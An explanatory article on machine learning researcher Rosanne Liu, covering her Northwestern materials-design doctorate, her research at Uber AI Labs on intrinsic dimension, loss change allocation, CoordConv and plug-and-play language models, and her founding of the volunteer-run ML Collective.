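# Rosanne Liu: career, research and community work in machine learning

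## How did Rosanne Liu get from Northwestern to Uber AI Labs?

Rosanne Liu is a machine learning researcher and the co-founder and executive director of ML Collective, a non-profit that offers free research training and mentorship. Her 2024 speaker biography at ICLR, a machine learning conference, also lists her as a manager at Google DeepMind. Earlier, she was a founding member of Uber AI Labs, the research group that Uber set up in December 2016. She had recently finished a doctorate on computer methods for discovering materials when she joined.

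Most of the record of her career consists of interviews and short biographies like the one at ICLR, which speakers usually write themselves. Her studies are better documented. Her degrees and their dates come from *Ruoqian Liu*, a page from the Northwestern University research centre where she was a graduate student, and *Ruoqian Rosanne Liu*, an entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's public database of doctorates. Two podcasts, The Gradient's *Rosanne Liu* (2022) and Super Data Science's *Deep Learning Classics and Trends, with Dr. Rosanne Liu* (2024), help date her later career.

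| Date | Degree or post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Bachelor's degree, Fudan University; master's degree, University of Michigan-Dearborn | Northwestern University |
| 2012–2016 | PhD in computer science, Northwestern University | Northwestern University; Mathematics Genealogy Project |
| From December 2016 | Founding member of Uber AI Labs, where she served as a senior research scientist | Super Data Science |
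| Since 2018 | Organiser of the weekly reading group Deep Learning: Classics and Trends | Super Data Science |
| Since 2020 | Co-founder, with Jason Yosinski, and executive director of ML Collective | Super Data Science |
| By June 2022 | Research scientist at Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind | The Gradient |
| 2022–2024 | Diversity, equity and inclusion chair of ICLR, and in 2023 also of NeurIPS | ICLR |

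### Neural networks, training and papers

Liu studies neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image generators. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, called parameters, then adds up the products and applies a simple curve or cut-off to each sum. The last layer produces the numbers that someone wants, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A small network has thousands of parameters, and a large one has hundreds of billions.

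The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The researcher feeds in examples with known answers and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The training program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little that way. It repeats this process, often many thousands of times. Each round normally uses only a small random batch of examples, so a step that lowers the loss on that batch may raise it on the others. At Uber, Liu and her colleagues later measured how much each parameter helps or hurts during training.

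Machine learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, where other researchers review each paper before the organisers accept it. Careers depend on these acceptances. Liu told Super Data Science that the usual route is to enter a PhD programme, learn to publish, accumulate papers, and hope that the resulting reputation brings a professorship or a research job at a technology company. In a 2021 Weights & Biases interview, *Rosanne Liu — Conducting Fundamental ML Research as a Nonprofit*, she was less sure that this route still worked. She argued that newcomers choose research because they saw people a few years ahead of them win recognition with a paper, but by the time they arrive, the field is so crowded that a paper counts for less.

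### Two engineering degrees and a doctorate

Liu's first two degrees, from Fudan in Shanghai and from Michigan-Dearborn, were in electrical engineering. At Northwestern she switched to computer science. Advised by Alok Choudhary, she worked at the Center for Ultra-scale Computing and Information Security in the Electrical Engineering and Computer Science Department. Her page there listed her interests as artificial intelligence, machine learning and the mining of large scientific data sets. Her 2016 thesis was titled *Multi-Contextual Representation and Learning with Applications in Materials Knowledge Discovery*. "Representation" here means the choice of numbers a program uses to describe something, in this case a material, so that it can learn from examples.

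Rosanne Liu published her papers from these years under the name Ruoqian Liu. The Mathematics Genealogy Project gives her full name as Ruoqian Rosanne Liu. Her adviser, Choudhary, also co-wrote Ruoqian Liu's work on materials, and Rosanne Liu's later biographies mention both the Northwestern doctorate and the search for new materials.

One of those biographies, which Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, published with a recorded talk, says Liu used neural networks "while at school" to help discover materials and to optimise fuel efficiency in hybrid vehicles. "At school" could mean either American university, but the vehicle work probably belongs to Michigan-Dearborn. A year before she reached Northwestern, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Real time vehicle speed predition using gas-kinetic traffic modeling*, forecast traffic speeds with equations that treat cars on a road somewhat like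 particles in a gas. They reported good predictions on real traffic data. Three of her co-authors, Yi Lu Murphey, Jungme Park and Ming Kuang, then worked on *Intelligent Hybrid Vehicle Power Control* (Masrur, Kuang and colleagues, 2012), which applied machine learning to a hybrid's use of power. Dearborn's electrical engineering department issued the work.

Liu did not co-write the hybrid paper, so the link is circumstantial. It still makes sense, because a hybrid has to divide the work between engine and battery, and it can do so more efficiently with a forecast of its upcoming speed.

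### A search for better alloys

*A predictive machine learning approach for microstructure optimization and materials design* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), from the third year of Liu's doctorate, is a clear example of her work at Northwestern. It is about Galfenol, an alloy of iron and gallium that changes shape in a magnetic field. Engineers can use that property in sensors, sonar devices and small generators that turn vibration into electricity. Single crystals of Galfenol respond most strongly but are expensive to prepare, so a cheaper material made of many small crystals would be useful if the crystals pointed in a favourable mix of directions.

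Physicists already had models that start from such a mix and compute the alloy's stiffness, strength and response to a magnet. The designer has the opposite problem of finding a mix that gives the desired properties. This is much harder because dozens of numbers describe each mix (one for the share of crystal at each orientation), the desired properties often conflict, and several quite different mixes may be equally good.

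Liu and colleagues studied the space of possible mixes before searching it. They generated about 145,000 random mixes, computed the property of interest for each, and kept the best and worst quarters, 36,250 mixes each. They combined votes from four statistical methods to rank the variables by how well they separated good mixes from bad, which gave an order in which to adjust them. They then used a decision tree, a model that predicts a category from a series of yes-or-no thresholds, to predict whether a mix would fall in the good group or the bad one. The tree's thresholds showed where in each variable's range the good mixes lay. In the search for the least stiff alloy, one rule from the tree cut the range of one variable by 99% and those of three others by 80% or more. The researchers then searched the reduced space one variable at a time.

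They tried the method on five design problems and compared it with a million random guesses, a guided search from 100 random starting points, and a standard optimisation algorithm suited to each problem. It matched or beat the best of these on all five problems. The least stiff alloy it found had a Young's modulus (the usual measure of stiffness) of 86.0 gigapascals, compared with 89.6 for the guided search and 127.6 for the random guesses. On a combined measure, strength times magnetic response divided by stiffness, its solution scored more than twice as high as the next best. It also took 82% less time than the guided search on average. On the stiffness problem, it took about 12 minutes, compared with about 79 for the guided search.

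The gain varied by problem. In the two problems where the property depends linearly on the mix, linear programming, a textbook method, reached the same optimum in under a second. In one of these, the learned search found three equally good mixes for maximum strength, while linear programming found one. In a problem with two target properties, the learned search found 26 distinct solutions and the guided search found nine. A long list is useful because cheap manufacturing processes can produce only some mixes. Liu and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and did not make or test any of the alloys they designed.

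They did not use a neural network either, so the biographies' line about neural networks and novel materials must refer to other work from her doctorate or use the term loosely. The alloy paper still resembles her later research. It describes a search in many dimensions that becomes manageable once most of the space is ruled out, and at Uber she studied how few dimensions a neural network needs for training.

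### Uber buys Geometric Intelligence

Uber got its AI laboratory by buying Geometric Intelligence, a two-year-old and almost unknown company in New York. *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company* (Metz, 2016) names two well-known founders: Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering at Cambridge. Thirteen other researchers from universities worked with them. Harvard SEAS's *Bemis’ startup acquired by Uber* names a third co-founder, Doug Bemis, who ran the technology.

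The start-up aimed to develop machine learning that needs less data. Ordinary neural networks learn from very large numbers of examples, whereas people often need only a few, and Geometric Intelligence looked to cognitive science, the study of how minds work, for better methods. Outsiders could not easily tell how much progress it had made. According to *Uber Just Bought a Startup You’ve Never Heard Of* (Marinova, 2016), the company had reportedly never published research or offered a product by the time of the sale, and its value lay in its staff of 15. Uber did not disclose the price.

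Uber announced the purchase and the new laboratory together on 5 December 2016. Jeff Holden, the company's chief product officer, wrote in *Founding Uber AI Labs* (2016) that the 15 members of Geometric Intelligence would form the "initial core" of a division in San Francisco, with Marcus as director. The whole staff was to move there from New York, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber buys Geometric Intelligence to expand its push into AI* (2016). Marinova (2017) reported that Uber made Ghahramani its chief scientist in March 2017, with responsibility for the laboratory.

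Holden presented the laboratory's task as basic research with a commercial use. He argued that moving people and goods through the real world is a hard problem for machine intelligence at every level, including choosing a route, predicting when a car or a meal will arrive, and matching passengers who share a ride. He also listed self-driving cars and aircraft. The laboratory reported to Holden, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Creates AI Lab, Buying Startup Geometric Intelligence* (2016), which tied the group to the business. The announcement did not specify how much freedom its researchers would have to study questions with no obvious connection to rides.

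Liu may have joined Uber with the start-up, Geometric Intelligence, or Uber may have hired her separately for the new laboratory. The first seems more likely, because her biography at Cohere For AI lists her as one of 15 founding members of Uber AI Labs, and Geometric Intelligence brought exactly 15 people. If these are the same 15, she was already working for Marcus and Ghahramani by the end of the year in which she took her doctorate. But this is an inference from a matching headcount. Geometric Intelligence appears in neither that biography nor her staff profile, Google Research's *Rosanne Liu*, and Holden named nobody on the team except Marcus.

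The Cohere For AI biography also describes her as "the only woman" among the 15, and it is the only source for that claim. Press coverage of the sale named Marcus, Ghahramani, Bemis and Jeff Clune, a specialist in evolutionary algorithms. All four are men, which is consistent with the claim, but the coverage did not name the other eleven people.

Liu may have met Jason Yosinski, the most important colleague in the rest of her career, at Uber, where they are first recorded working closely together. Yosinski is a machine learning researcher interested in neural network representations, the patterns of numbers that form inside a network as it processes its input. In 2018 he and Liu started a paper-reading group for the laboratory. They invited outside speakers, people from elsewhere began attending, and Liu opened the group to them. It became Deep Learning: Classics and Trends and continued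 after they left Uber.

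## What did she and her collaborators discover at Uber?

Liu and Yosinski published their first paper together in April 2018. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) examines how many parameters a neural network really needs. Liu chose it when the host of Super Data Science asked which of her projects was special to her. The lead author, Chunyuan Li, was an intern from Duke University. Liu, the third of the four authors, recalled that he was their first intern and that neither she nor Yosinski knew how to manage one.

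### Training in a few random directions

Li and colleagues start with a puzzle whose answer they can work out by hand. The goal is to adjust 1,000 numbers, in ten groups of 100, so that the first group adds up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Because there are only ten conditions to meet, any solution can be changed in 990 independent directions and still be a solution, for example by raising one number in a group and lowering another by the same amount. The puzzle's intrinsic dimension is 1,000 minus 990, or 10.

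Nobody can count the conditions for a real neural network in this way, so the researchers restrict training and see how much restriction it can bear. They write the network's parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ is the full list of D parameters, θ₀ is their random starting point, and P is a fixed matrix of random numbers with D rows and d columns. Training changes only z, a short list of d numbers that all start at zero. Each column of P is a direction, so changing one entry of z moves every parameter in the network at once, each by its own fixed proportion.

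The researchers train the network normally to get a baseline. They then retrain it with increasing values of d, starting small, until the restricted network reaches 90% of the baseline's performance. If normal training gives 98% accuracy, for example, the restricted network has to reach 88.2%. They also tried requiring 100% of the baseline, but the resulting d varied widely because of tiny differences in accuracy.

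Freezing most of the parameters and training the rest would be simpler, but, as Liu told Super Data Science, one might freeze the wrong 90%. If someone tries to solve the puzzle by training just ten of the 1,000 numbers, and all ten are in the first group, the other nine sums can never change. A random direction moves numbers in every group, so ten random directions are almost certain to be enough. Similarly, in ordinary space, a randomly placed line will almost surely miss another line, but a randomly placed plane will almost surely cross it. With a random P, the point at which solutions appear depends on how many solutions there are and hardly at all on which parameters the researcher chooses.

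For real networks the set of solutions may be curved, and then a crossing isn't guaranteed, so the method gives an estimate. The random choice of P seems to matter little, since repeated runs on 20 networks gave similar results.

### From handwritten digits to Pong

The main test case was MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network takes in 784 pixels, passes them through two layers of 200 units and gives ten outputs, using 199,210 parameters in total. It reached the 90% mark with about 750 trainable numbers, equal to about 0.4% of the parameter count.

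The other tasks included CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and three reinforcement learning problems, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. In the table, "fully connected" means that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the image.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension | Share |
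|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Making a simulated human walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 | 0.4% |
| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

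On this scale, walking is about as hard as reading digits, and Pong is in the same range as CIFAR-10. These comparisons are rough because the threshold is 90% of the network's normal performance, and the convolutional network normally reached 99% accuracy on MNIST but only 58% on CIFAR-10. The learning algorithm may also affect the result, since a similar pole-balancing task gave a figure of 25 instead of 4 with a different algorithm. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the researchers could establish only that the figure was above 500,000.

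When Li and colleagues compared 20 fully connected networks of different sizes on MNIST, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24.1 but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every extra parameter just added one more direction in which a solution could move without getting worse. They suggest that this is why large networks are easier to train.

The measure also depends on how well a network suits its task. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, the fully connected network still needed 750 numbers, because the arrangement of pixels makes no difference to it. The convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels being related, so its figure rose from 290 to 1,400. With random labels, which a network can only memorise, a larger fully connected network needed 190,000.

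Researchers still use the method. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) applied it to networks that solve physical equations and found that training in ten random directions was enough to match the full network's loss, though it took longer. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) is more critical, showing that the measured value depends on the training algorithm and on how close the loss must be to the full network's. In its experiments, deleting a network's smallest parameters and retraining the rest often gave a low loss with fewer parameters than random directions did. Success in a small random subspace is therefore evidence that a network has more parameters than it needs, but other methods may train it with even fewer.

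### The link to LoRA

The idea became more influential when researchers applied it to fine-tuning, in which a language model trained on general text is trained further for a particular task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta called their work a "direct extension" of the Uber paper. They kept the formula but set θ₀ to the trained model's parameters instead of random ones.

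RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, needed only 322 trainable numbers to reach 90% of its normal fine-tuned performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A refined version of the method, which also learns how strongly to adjust each layer, needed only 207.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that larger models tended to need fewer numbers, and that one model needed fewer and fewer as its general training went on. Size had made little difference in the Uber experiments, but those networks started from random parameters and had to learn everything. A trained language model already has most of what a task requires.

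Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) turned this into a practical tool in *LoRA*. They write that they "take inspiration from" both earlier papers, and the reference list confirms that one is by Li, Farkhoor, Liu and Yosinski. But they credit only Aghajanyan and colleagues where they introduce the method.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works on the weight matrices, the tables of parameters inside each layer. It leaves an original matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

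W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, as in the language model GPT-3, it contains about 151 million numbers. In the smallest version of LoRA, B is a single column and A is a single row, so together they contain 24,576 numbers. Adding such a pair to two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers gives 4.7 million trainable parameters, compared with 175 billion parameters in the model itself. With only these trained, GPT-3 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% after full fine-tuning. It did slightly better than full fine-tuning on two other tasks.

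Both methods assume that useful changes to a large model have few degrees of freedom. The Uber method chooses directions at random and trains only how far to move along each, while LoRA trains both B and A, so its directions adapt to the task. LoRA also handles each matrix separately, whereas P connects every parameter in the network. As a result, LoRA trains millions of numbers instead of hundreds, but it avoids the memory P would need. For RoBERTa-Large, an ordinary matrix with 1,000 random directions would take up 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues had to use a mathematical shortcut to avoid storing it.

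Liu told Super Data Science that the LoRA paper cites hers as motivation, but that she did not know whether LoRA uses the same idea. Her paper and later work on language models both helped to inspire LoRA, but LoRA is a different method. Hu and colleagues doubt that very thin matrices will work for every task, and give the example of a task in a language that the model did not see in its general training.

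Later work has reduced the number of trained parameters much further. In 2025 John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab showed that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even in its smallest version, which still trains about 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues then trained only 13 in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their method, TinyLoRA, uses fixed random matrices to spread the effect of these few parameters through the model, which makes it closer to the Uber method than LoRA is.

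Reinforcement learning raised the score of a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, by training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. In this method, the model tries its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. Training 13 parameters on written-out solutions instead raised the score only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that written solutions contain many details that don't matter for the answer, which the model also has to store.

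Training more than 13 parameters improved the same model's scores further on six maths tests, most of them harder. Its average was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 parameters trained, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all of them. The results cover only mathematics, and smaller models gained less. Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems, and models from the Llama family needed about ten times as many parameters for the same performance. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that the model already contains the knowledge needed to solve the problems, and training only has to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. If so, the result shows how little the model had to change, but it is weak evidence about how hard mathematics is to learn from scratch.

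### Which parameters help during training?

*LCA* (Lan et al., 2019) used Loss Change Allocation to study what each parameter does during training, whereas intrinsic dimension measures how many directions a network needs. Janice Lan, then a resident at Uber, led the work, with Liu as second author and Hattie Zhou and Yosinski as the other co-authors.

The method splits each change in the loss among the parameters. For parameter i at one training step, its share is

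Aᵢ = gᵢ × Δθᵢ

where Δθᵢ is how far the parameter moved and gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss on the whole training set changes as that parameter increases. A negative share means that the parameter helped to lower the loss, and a positive share means that it hurt. Here is an invented step for a network with two parameters:

| | Gradient | Movement | Share of loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
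| Parameter 1 | −2.0 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Parameter 2 | +1.0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Whole network | | | −0.15 |

The step lowers the loss by 0.15, but it would have lowered it by 0.20 if parameter 2 had not moved the wrong way. Training on small batches can cause such wrong moves.

The simple product is accurate only for very small steps, because the gradient changes along the way. Lan and colleagues averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, giving the middle one four times the weight of each of the others, and divided the step further where necessary. For one image network, the simple product overstated the total fall in loss by almost 1,200%, while the corrected version was off by 0.03%.

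They found that barely more than half of the parameters help at any given step. The average ranged from 50% to 58% across the networks they tested, excluding parameters with no effect. Most parameters help about half the time and hurt about half the time, so there is no fixed group of helpful or harmful ones. The network improves because the helpful movements add up to slightly more than the harmful ones. Liu told Weights & Biases that some noise is expected when training on small batches, but that the amount surprised the team.

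When the researchers added up the shares by layer, they were surprised to find that the first and last layers of a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, raised the loss over the whole of training on CIFAR-10. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved the final result. The researchers suspected that this layer was reacting too late. Training often uses momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each update, and at the usual setting the gradient information is on average nine steps old. When they reduced this delay for the last layer alone, it began to lower the loss, though neighbouring layers then did worse. Liu said in the same interview that people should use a different momentum for the last layer, but she did not know whether anyone did.

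The effect did not appear in the two simpler networks that the team trained on MNIST, where every layer helped. Loss Change Allocation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs gradients over the entire training set at every step. Lan and colleagues tested it only on small image datasets.

### Giving image networks a sense of position

Liu was the first author of *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution* (2018), a paper with Lehman and colleagues about an unexpected weakness in convolutional networks. The team gave a network two coordinates and tested whether it could light up the matching pixel on a 64-by-64 canvas. They arrived at this task by trying simpler and simpler problems after larger image models had failed.

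A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. This helps it recognise a cat in any corner, but the filters have no direct information about where they are. The best ordinary network needed about 200,000 parameters and over an hour of training to get only 86% of unseen positions right, even though the training examples surrounded them. When the researchers kept a quarter of the canvas out of training, ordinary networks got almost nothing right there.

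Their remedy, CoordConv, adds two layers of numbers to the input, one giving each pixel's row and the other its column. A network that doesn't need position can learn to ignore them. With CoordConv, a network of 7,500 parameters reached 100% accuracy in 10 to 20 seconds, including on the missing quarter.

Liu and her co-authors acknowledge that other researchers had already fed coordinates into particular systems. Their own contribution was to isolate the problem and offer a general fix. The evidence beyond toy tasks was preliminary. Programs playing Atari scored significantly higher with CoordConv on some games but not others, and never scored significantly lower.

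### Steering a language model without retraining it

By 2019 language models could write fluent text, but it was hard to control its topic or mood without costly retraining. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) presented a way to steer a model while it writes. Sumanth Dathathri led the project as an intern, and Liu and Yosinski were joint senior authors.

According to this paper, Liu developed the idea with Dathathri and Yosinski, ran early experiments, and worked on controlling several attributes at once. She also built the human evaluation with Lan and coordinated the code release.

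The method pairs a large language model, in this case GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, with a tiny model that scores text for the desired quality. The tiny model can be a list of words about a topic or a classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. Before GPT-2 chooses each word or word fragment, the program makes three to ten small changes to GPT-2's internal record of the text so far, each calculated to raise the score. GPT-2 then continues from the altered record, with its parameters unchanged.

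Optimizing only for a high score soon produces unnatural text, so the method also keeps GPT-2's predictions close to those it would make without steering. In automated tests and human ratings, the method matched and often beat two alternatives on relevance and fluency. One was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive text, and the other was CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to follow fixed control codes.

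The user still has to trade control against fluency, and the repeated calculations slow down the generation of each word. Later researchers kept the basic arrangement but replaced the component that evaluates the text. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) credits Dathathri and colleagues with a new approach to controlling text and describes a successor, GeDi, that guides the large model with small language models trained for the purpose.

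## Why did she co-found ML Collective, and how does it work?

Uber announced on 18 May 2020 that it would close AI Labs. The pandemic had cut its rides business by 80% in April, as Abril (2020) reported in *Uber’s new plan*. The company also announced 3,000 layoffs that day, which, together with 3,700 job cuts earlier in the month, removed a quarter of its staff. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, wanted to concentrate on rides and deliveries. Uber attributed the closure to "the necessary cost cuts and the increased focus on core" in a memo quoted in Synced's *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (2020). Uber had lost $8.5 billion in 2019 and planned to spend less even before the pandemic, and one analyst told Abril that the company had arguably needed such cuts already.

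Neither article mentions Liu, but shortly before NeurIPS in December 2020, she told Weights & Biases that she had been out of a job and looking for another. A timeline in ML Collective's *Town Hall* (2022), a set of slides for members, shows that by June 2020 "a bunch of us" no longer worked together but were still holding lab meetings. She therefore probably left when the laboratory closed or within weeks of it. It is unclear whether Uber laid her off or she resigned.

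### Two explanations and an older group

In the February 2021 Weights & Biases interview, Liu said ML Collective began with a misfortune. No employer offered the working environment she wanted, and she felt she was "getting rejected everywhere". She took this as a sign that she did not meet those employers' standards. Instead of trying to meet them, she decided to build a lab that chose people differently.

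Her explanation to Super Data Science in 2024 was less personal. She said that non-profits usually start from frustration with a problem in society, and that her frustration was with how researchers are trained. She called the path rigid and opaque. In her account, students enter graduate school because they think that is how people become researchers, without knowing what the training is for, and much then depends on whether they get a good adviser. She said there were many reasons behind the founding but did not mention the job search.

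The two accounts are compatible. The rejections explain why she acted in 2020, and the frustration explains why she set up free mentoring rather than, say, a start-up. The earlier account deserves more weight on what prompted her to act, because she gave it within months of the events and it is less flattering to her. She already described the frustration in that early interview, saying she had been mildly depressed while doing well-paid research in industry, because she saw everyone outside her own team as a competitor.

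Both accounts leave out that the group existed before 2020. According to the 2022 timeline, it began inside Uber in January 2017 as Deep Collective, and the reading group followed in June 2018. The members took the name ML Collective in August 2020. That December, after a successful social event at NeurIPS, they opened a server on Discord, a chat platform. So in 2020 Liu and Yosinski were moving an existing group out of Uber and opening it to outsiders.

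Another website in ML Collective's name, hosted on a website builder's domain, gives the same account and adds that Liu and Yosinski founded Deep Collective together. If so, they were already close colleagues a month after Uber set up the laboratory, and more than a year before their first joint paper. The members' slides confirm that the group existed and when it started, but not who founded it.

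The site's figures are much less reliable. Its ML Collective home page looks like a draft, with mentor profiles that resemble placeholders and a mention of a Slack community, although members meet on Discord. The page also lists more than 450 papers and over $2 million in grants of computing time. At the rate of $50,000 to $100,000 a year that Liu described in 2024, the grants would take 20 to 40 years to reach $2 million.

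### A lab without employees

ML Collective has been a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) charity since December 2021, so American donors can deduct their gifts. Volunteers run all of it. Members keep their own jobs or studies, pay nothing and can stay indefinitely. Liu told Weights & Biases that she particularly wanted people large laboratories were unlikely to hire, such as self-taught programmers without a doctorate and scientists changing fields. Senior researchers with nobody to supervise at work could also join and lead projects.

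ML Collective has no research agenda beyond machine learning itself. Liu compared the organisation to a university, which supports researchers without telling them all what to study. Any member can start and lead a project, then join somebody else's as a follower. When a member's topic is outside her knowledge, Liu tries to find them an expert.

The research jam, ML Collective's closest equivalent to a lab meeting, is an online session where people present unfinished work and get comments. According to ML Collective's home page, these sessions suit junior researchers working "in a vacuum". Experienced researchers can use them to present a one-page project idea for a beginner to take up, or can hold office hours to talk to people individually.

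Much of ML Collective's other activity happens in interest groups, which members run themselves. ML Collective's *Town Hall* (2021) describes how the reinforcement learning group tried a reading format in which each person studies a paper in a particular role, such as the hacker, who turns the paper's method into code. The sessions taught people a lot, but preparing a role properly took 5 to 15 hours, many members lacked the confidence to try, and the same few people ended up doing the work. The group went back to ordinary presentations and moved the coding into small teams. The faster of the first two teams spent one session reading a paper on A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and four sessions coding the algorithm in pairs.

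The group's conference socials also emphasize practice. In *Open Collaboration in ML Research* (2021), Liu, Yosinski and colleagues argued that newcomers need more than free courses, papers and code. In a description of a similar event at ICML, also titled *Open Collaboration in ML Research*, Ng, Gu and colleagues wrote that people have to practise whiteboarding, coding, plotting, debugging and writing with others.

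At the reading group, Deep Learning: Classics and Trends (DLCT), an author presents a paper each week. Liu announces the talk by email, sometimes with a quotation or a poem of her own. She told Super Data Science that she looks for papers that have had little publicity, partly to balance what gets attention on social media and partly because their authors are less busy. She especially wants junior authors to present because they need the practice. The meetings have been online since the pandemic, so people can join from anywhere.

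### How many people take part?

ML Collective published these counts at its first four town halls:

| Date | Discord members | DLCT subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2,090 | 2,086 |
| January 2022 | 2,560 | 2,313 |
| May 2022 | 3,385 | 2,598 |
| July 2022 | 3,754 | 2,776 |

Discord membership grew by 80% in those nine months. *The ML Collective Open Collaboration Social @ ICLR 2024* (Liu, Entezari and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 6,000 Discord members by May 2024 and more than 3,000 people in an email group. In an interview released that July, Liu put the DLCT mailing list at "probably like 4000".

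These figures count people who signed up, and joining a chat server takes a minute. Far fewer people help to run the group. Sixteen people signed the attendance list in ML Collective's *MLC Town Hall notes 7/10/22* (2022), when the server had 3,754 members, though signing was optional and a planning meeting attracts fewer people than a talk.

Computing time also goes to a small group. Liu said in 2024 that over the previous three years ML Collective had obtained $50,000 to $100,000 in computing credits, apparently per year, and divided them among 25 to 50 members. The average could be anywhere from $1,000 each ($50,000 among 50) to $4,000 ($100,000 among 25). If bigger grants were divided among more people, it would stay near $2,000.

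Credits do not guarantee access to hardware. In ML Collective's *MLC Town Hall notes 11/05/23* (2023), members complained that A100s, the Nvidia chips many of them wanted, were hard to get from Google or Amazon. Lambda, a rival supplier, charged a third or a quarter as much but also ran out.

### A paper from the months between laboratories

Liu kept publishing after Uber closed the laboratory. She told Weights & Biases in late 2020 that her latest project was on continual learning, in which one network learns a series of tasks. Ordinary training on a new task changes parameters that an earlier task relies on, so the network loses the old skill. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020), which Liu and Yosinski wrote with Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, prevents this by never changing the parameters. It appeared in June 2020, a month after Uber's announcement, so part of the work probably dates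 from her time there.

The idea grew out of an earlier Uber project. In 2019 Hattie Zhou, Lan, Liu and Yosinski found that a network with random, untrained parameters can perform far better than chance if someone switches off the right ones. They called the pattern of switches a supermask. The 2020 method finds a separate supermask for each task. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) writes the network's prediction for task k as

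p(y | x, k) = f(h(x; W ⊗ Mₖ))

Here x is the input, y is a possible answer, and W holds the fixed random parameters. Mₖ is the mask, a table of ones and zeros, and ⊗ multiplies matching entries. If three parameters are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, the network uses 0.5, 0 and 0.8. The function h turns the input into features, and f turns those features into a probability for each answer.

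To find a mask, the program scores every parameter and keeps only those with the highest scores, for example the top 10%. It then measures the loss and adjusts the scores to reduce it. The cut-off between keeping and dropping a parameter is a sudden jump, so there is no usable slope to guide the adjustment. *ImpressLearn* (2022) explains that the program solves this with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the jump when calculating how to change the scores.

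If the user names the task, the network loads the matching mask. If not, the program blends all the masks equally, measures how uncertain the network's answer is, and calculates which mask would reduce that uncertainty fastest if it had more weight. One such calculation was often enough to pick the right mask from 2,500. That test used versions of the MNIST digits with the pixels in different orders, so the tasks were easy.

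A mask needs one bit per parameter. For a network with a million parameters, that is 125 kilobytes, compared with 4 megabytes for a full copy at the usual 32 bits per parameter. But every new task adds another mask. A deeper limitation, according to *ImpressLearn*, is that keeping masks separate prevents tasks from interfering with one another but also stops the network from using one task to learn the next. *ImpressLearn* addresses both problems by building masks for new tasks from a fixed set of old ones.

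### Science without a job, and papers without a prize

Liu argued for ML Collective by saying that people can do science without being employed as scientists, just as artists may join a studio or make art on the side. But research needs collaborators, and researchers mostly work with others at their own institution, such as Google or Carnegie Mellon. As a newcomer, Liu had found it very hard to become anyone's collaborator.

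She also regards conference acceptance as partly luck. She told Weights & Biases that the same unchanged paper may be rejected twice and then accepted, so each submission is like a lottery ticket. She advised putting the work online and caring about its quality. But she still trusted peer-reviewed papers slightly more than others, and admitted that having a paper "helps so much in someone's career, at least for now". That makes her advice harder to follow for the people ML Collective most wants to help, because someone with no doctorate and no well-known employer has few other ways to show ability.

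She judges a paper's quality by how much it helps people understand. A paper that presents a complicated system and reports that it beats its rivals may be good engineering, but readers learn little unless the researchers also remove the parts one at a time to see which matter. She would like more papers that study one common technique exhaustively, find nothing amazing, and leave people understanding it 1% better. She also suggested that if most Americans published a single paper, they would trust science more, though she called this a "weird argument" and offered no evidence.

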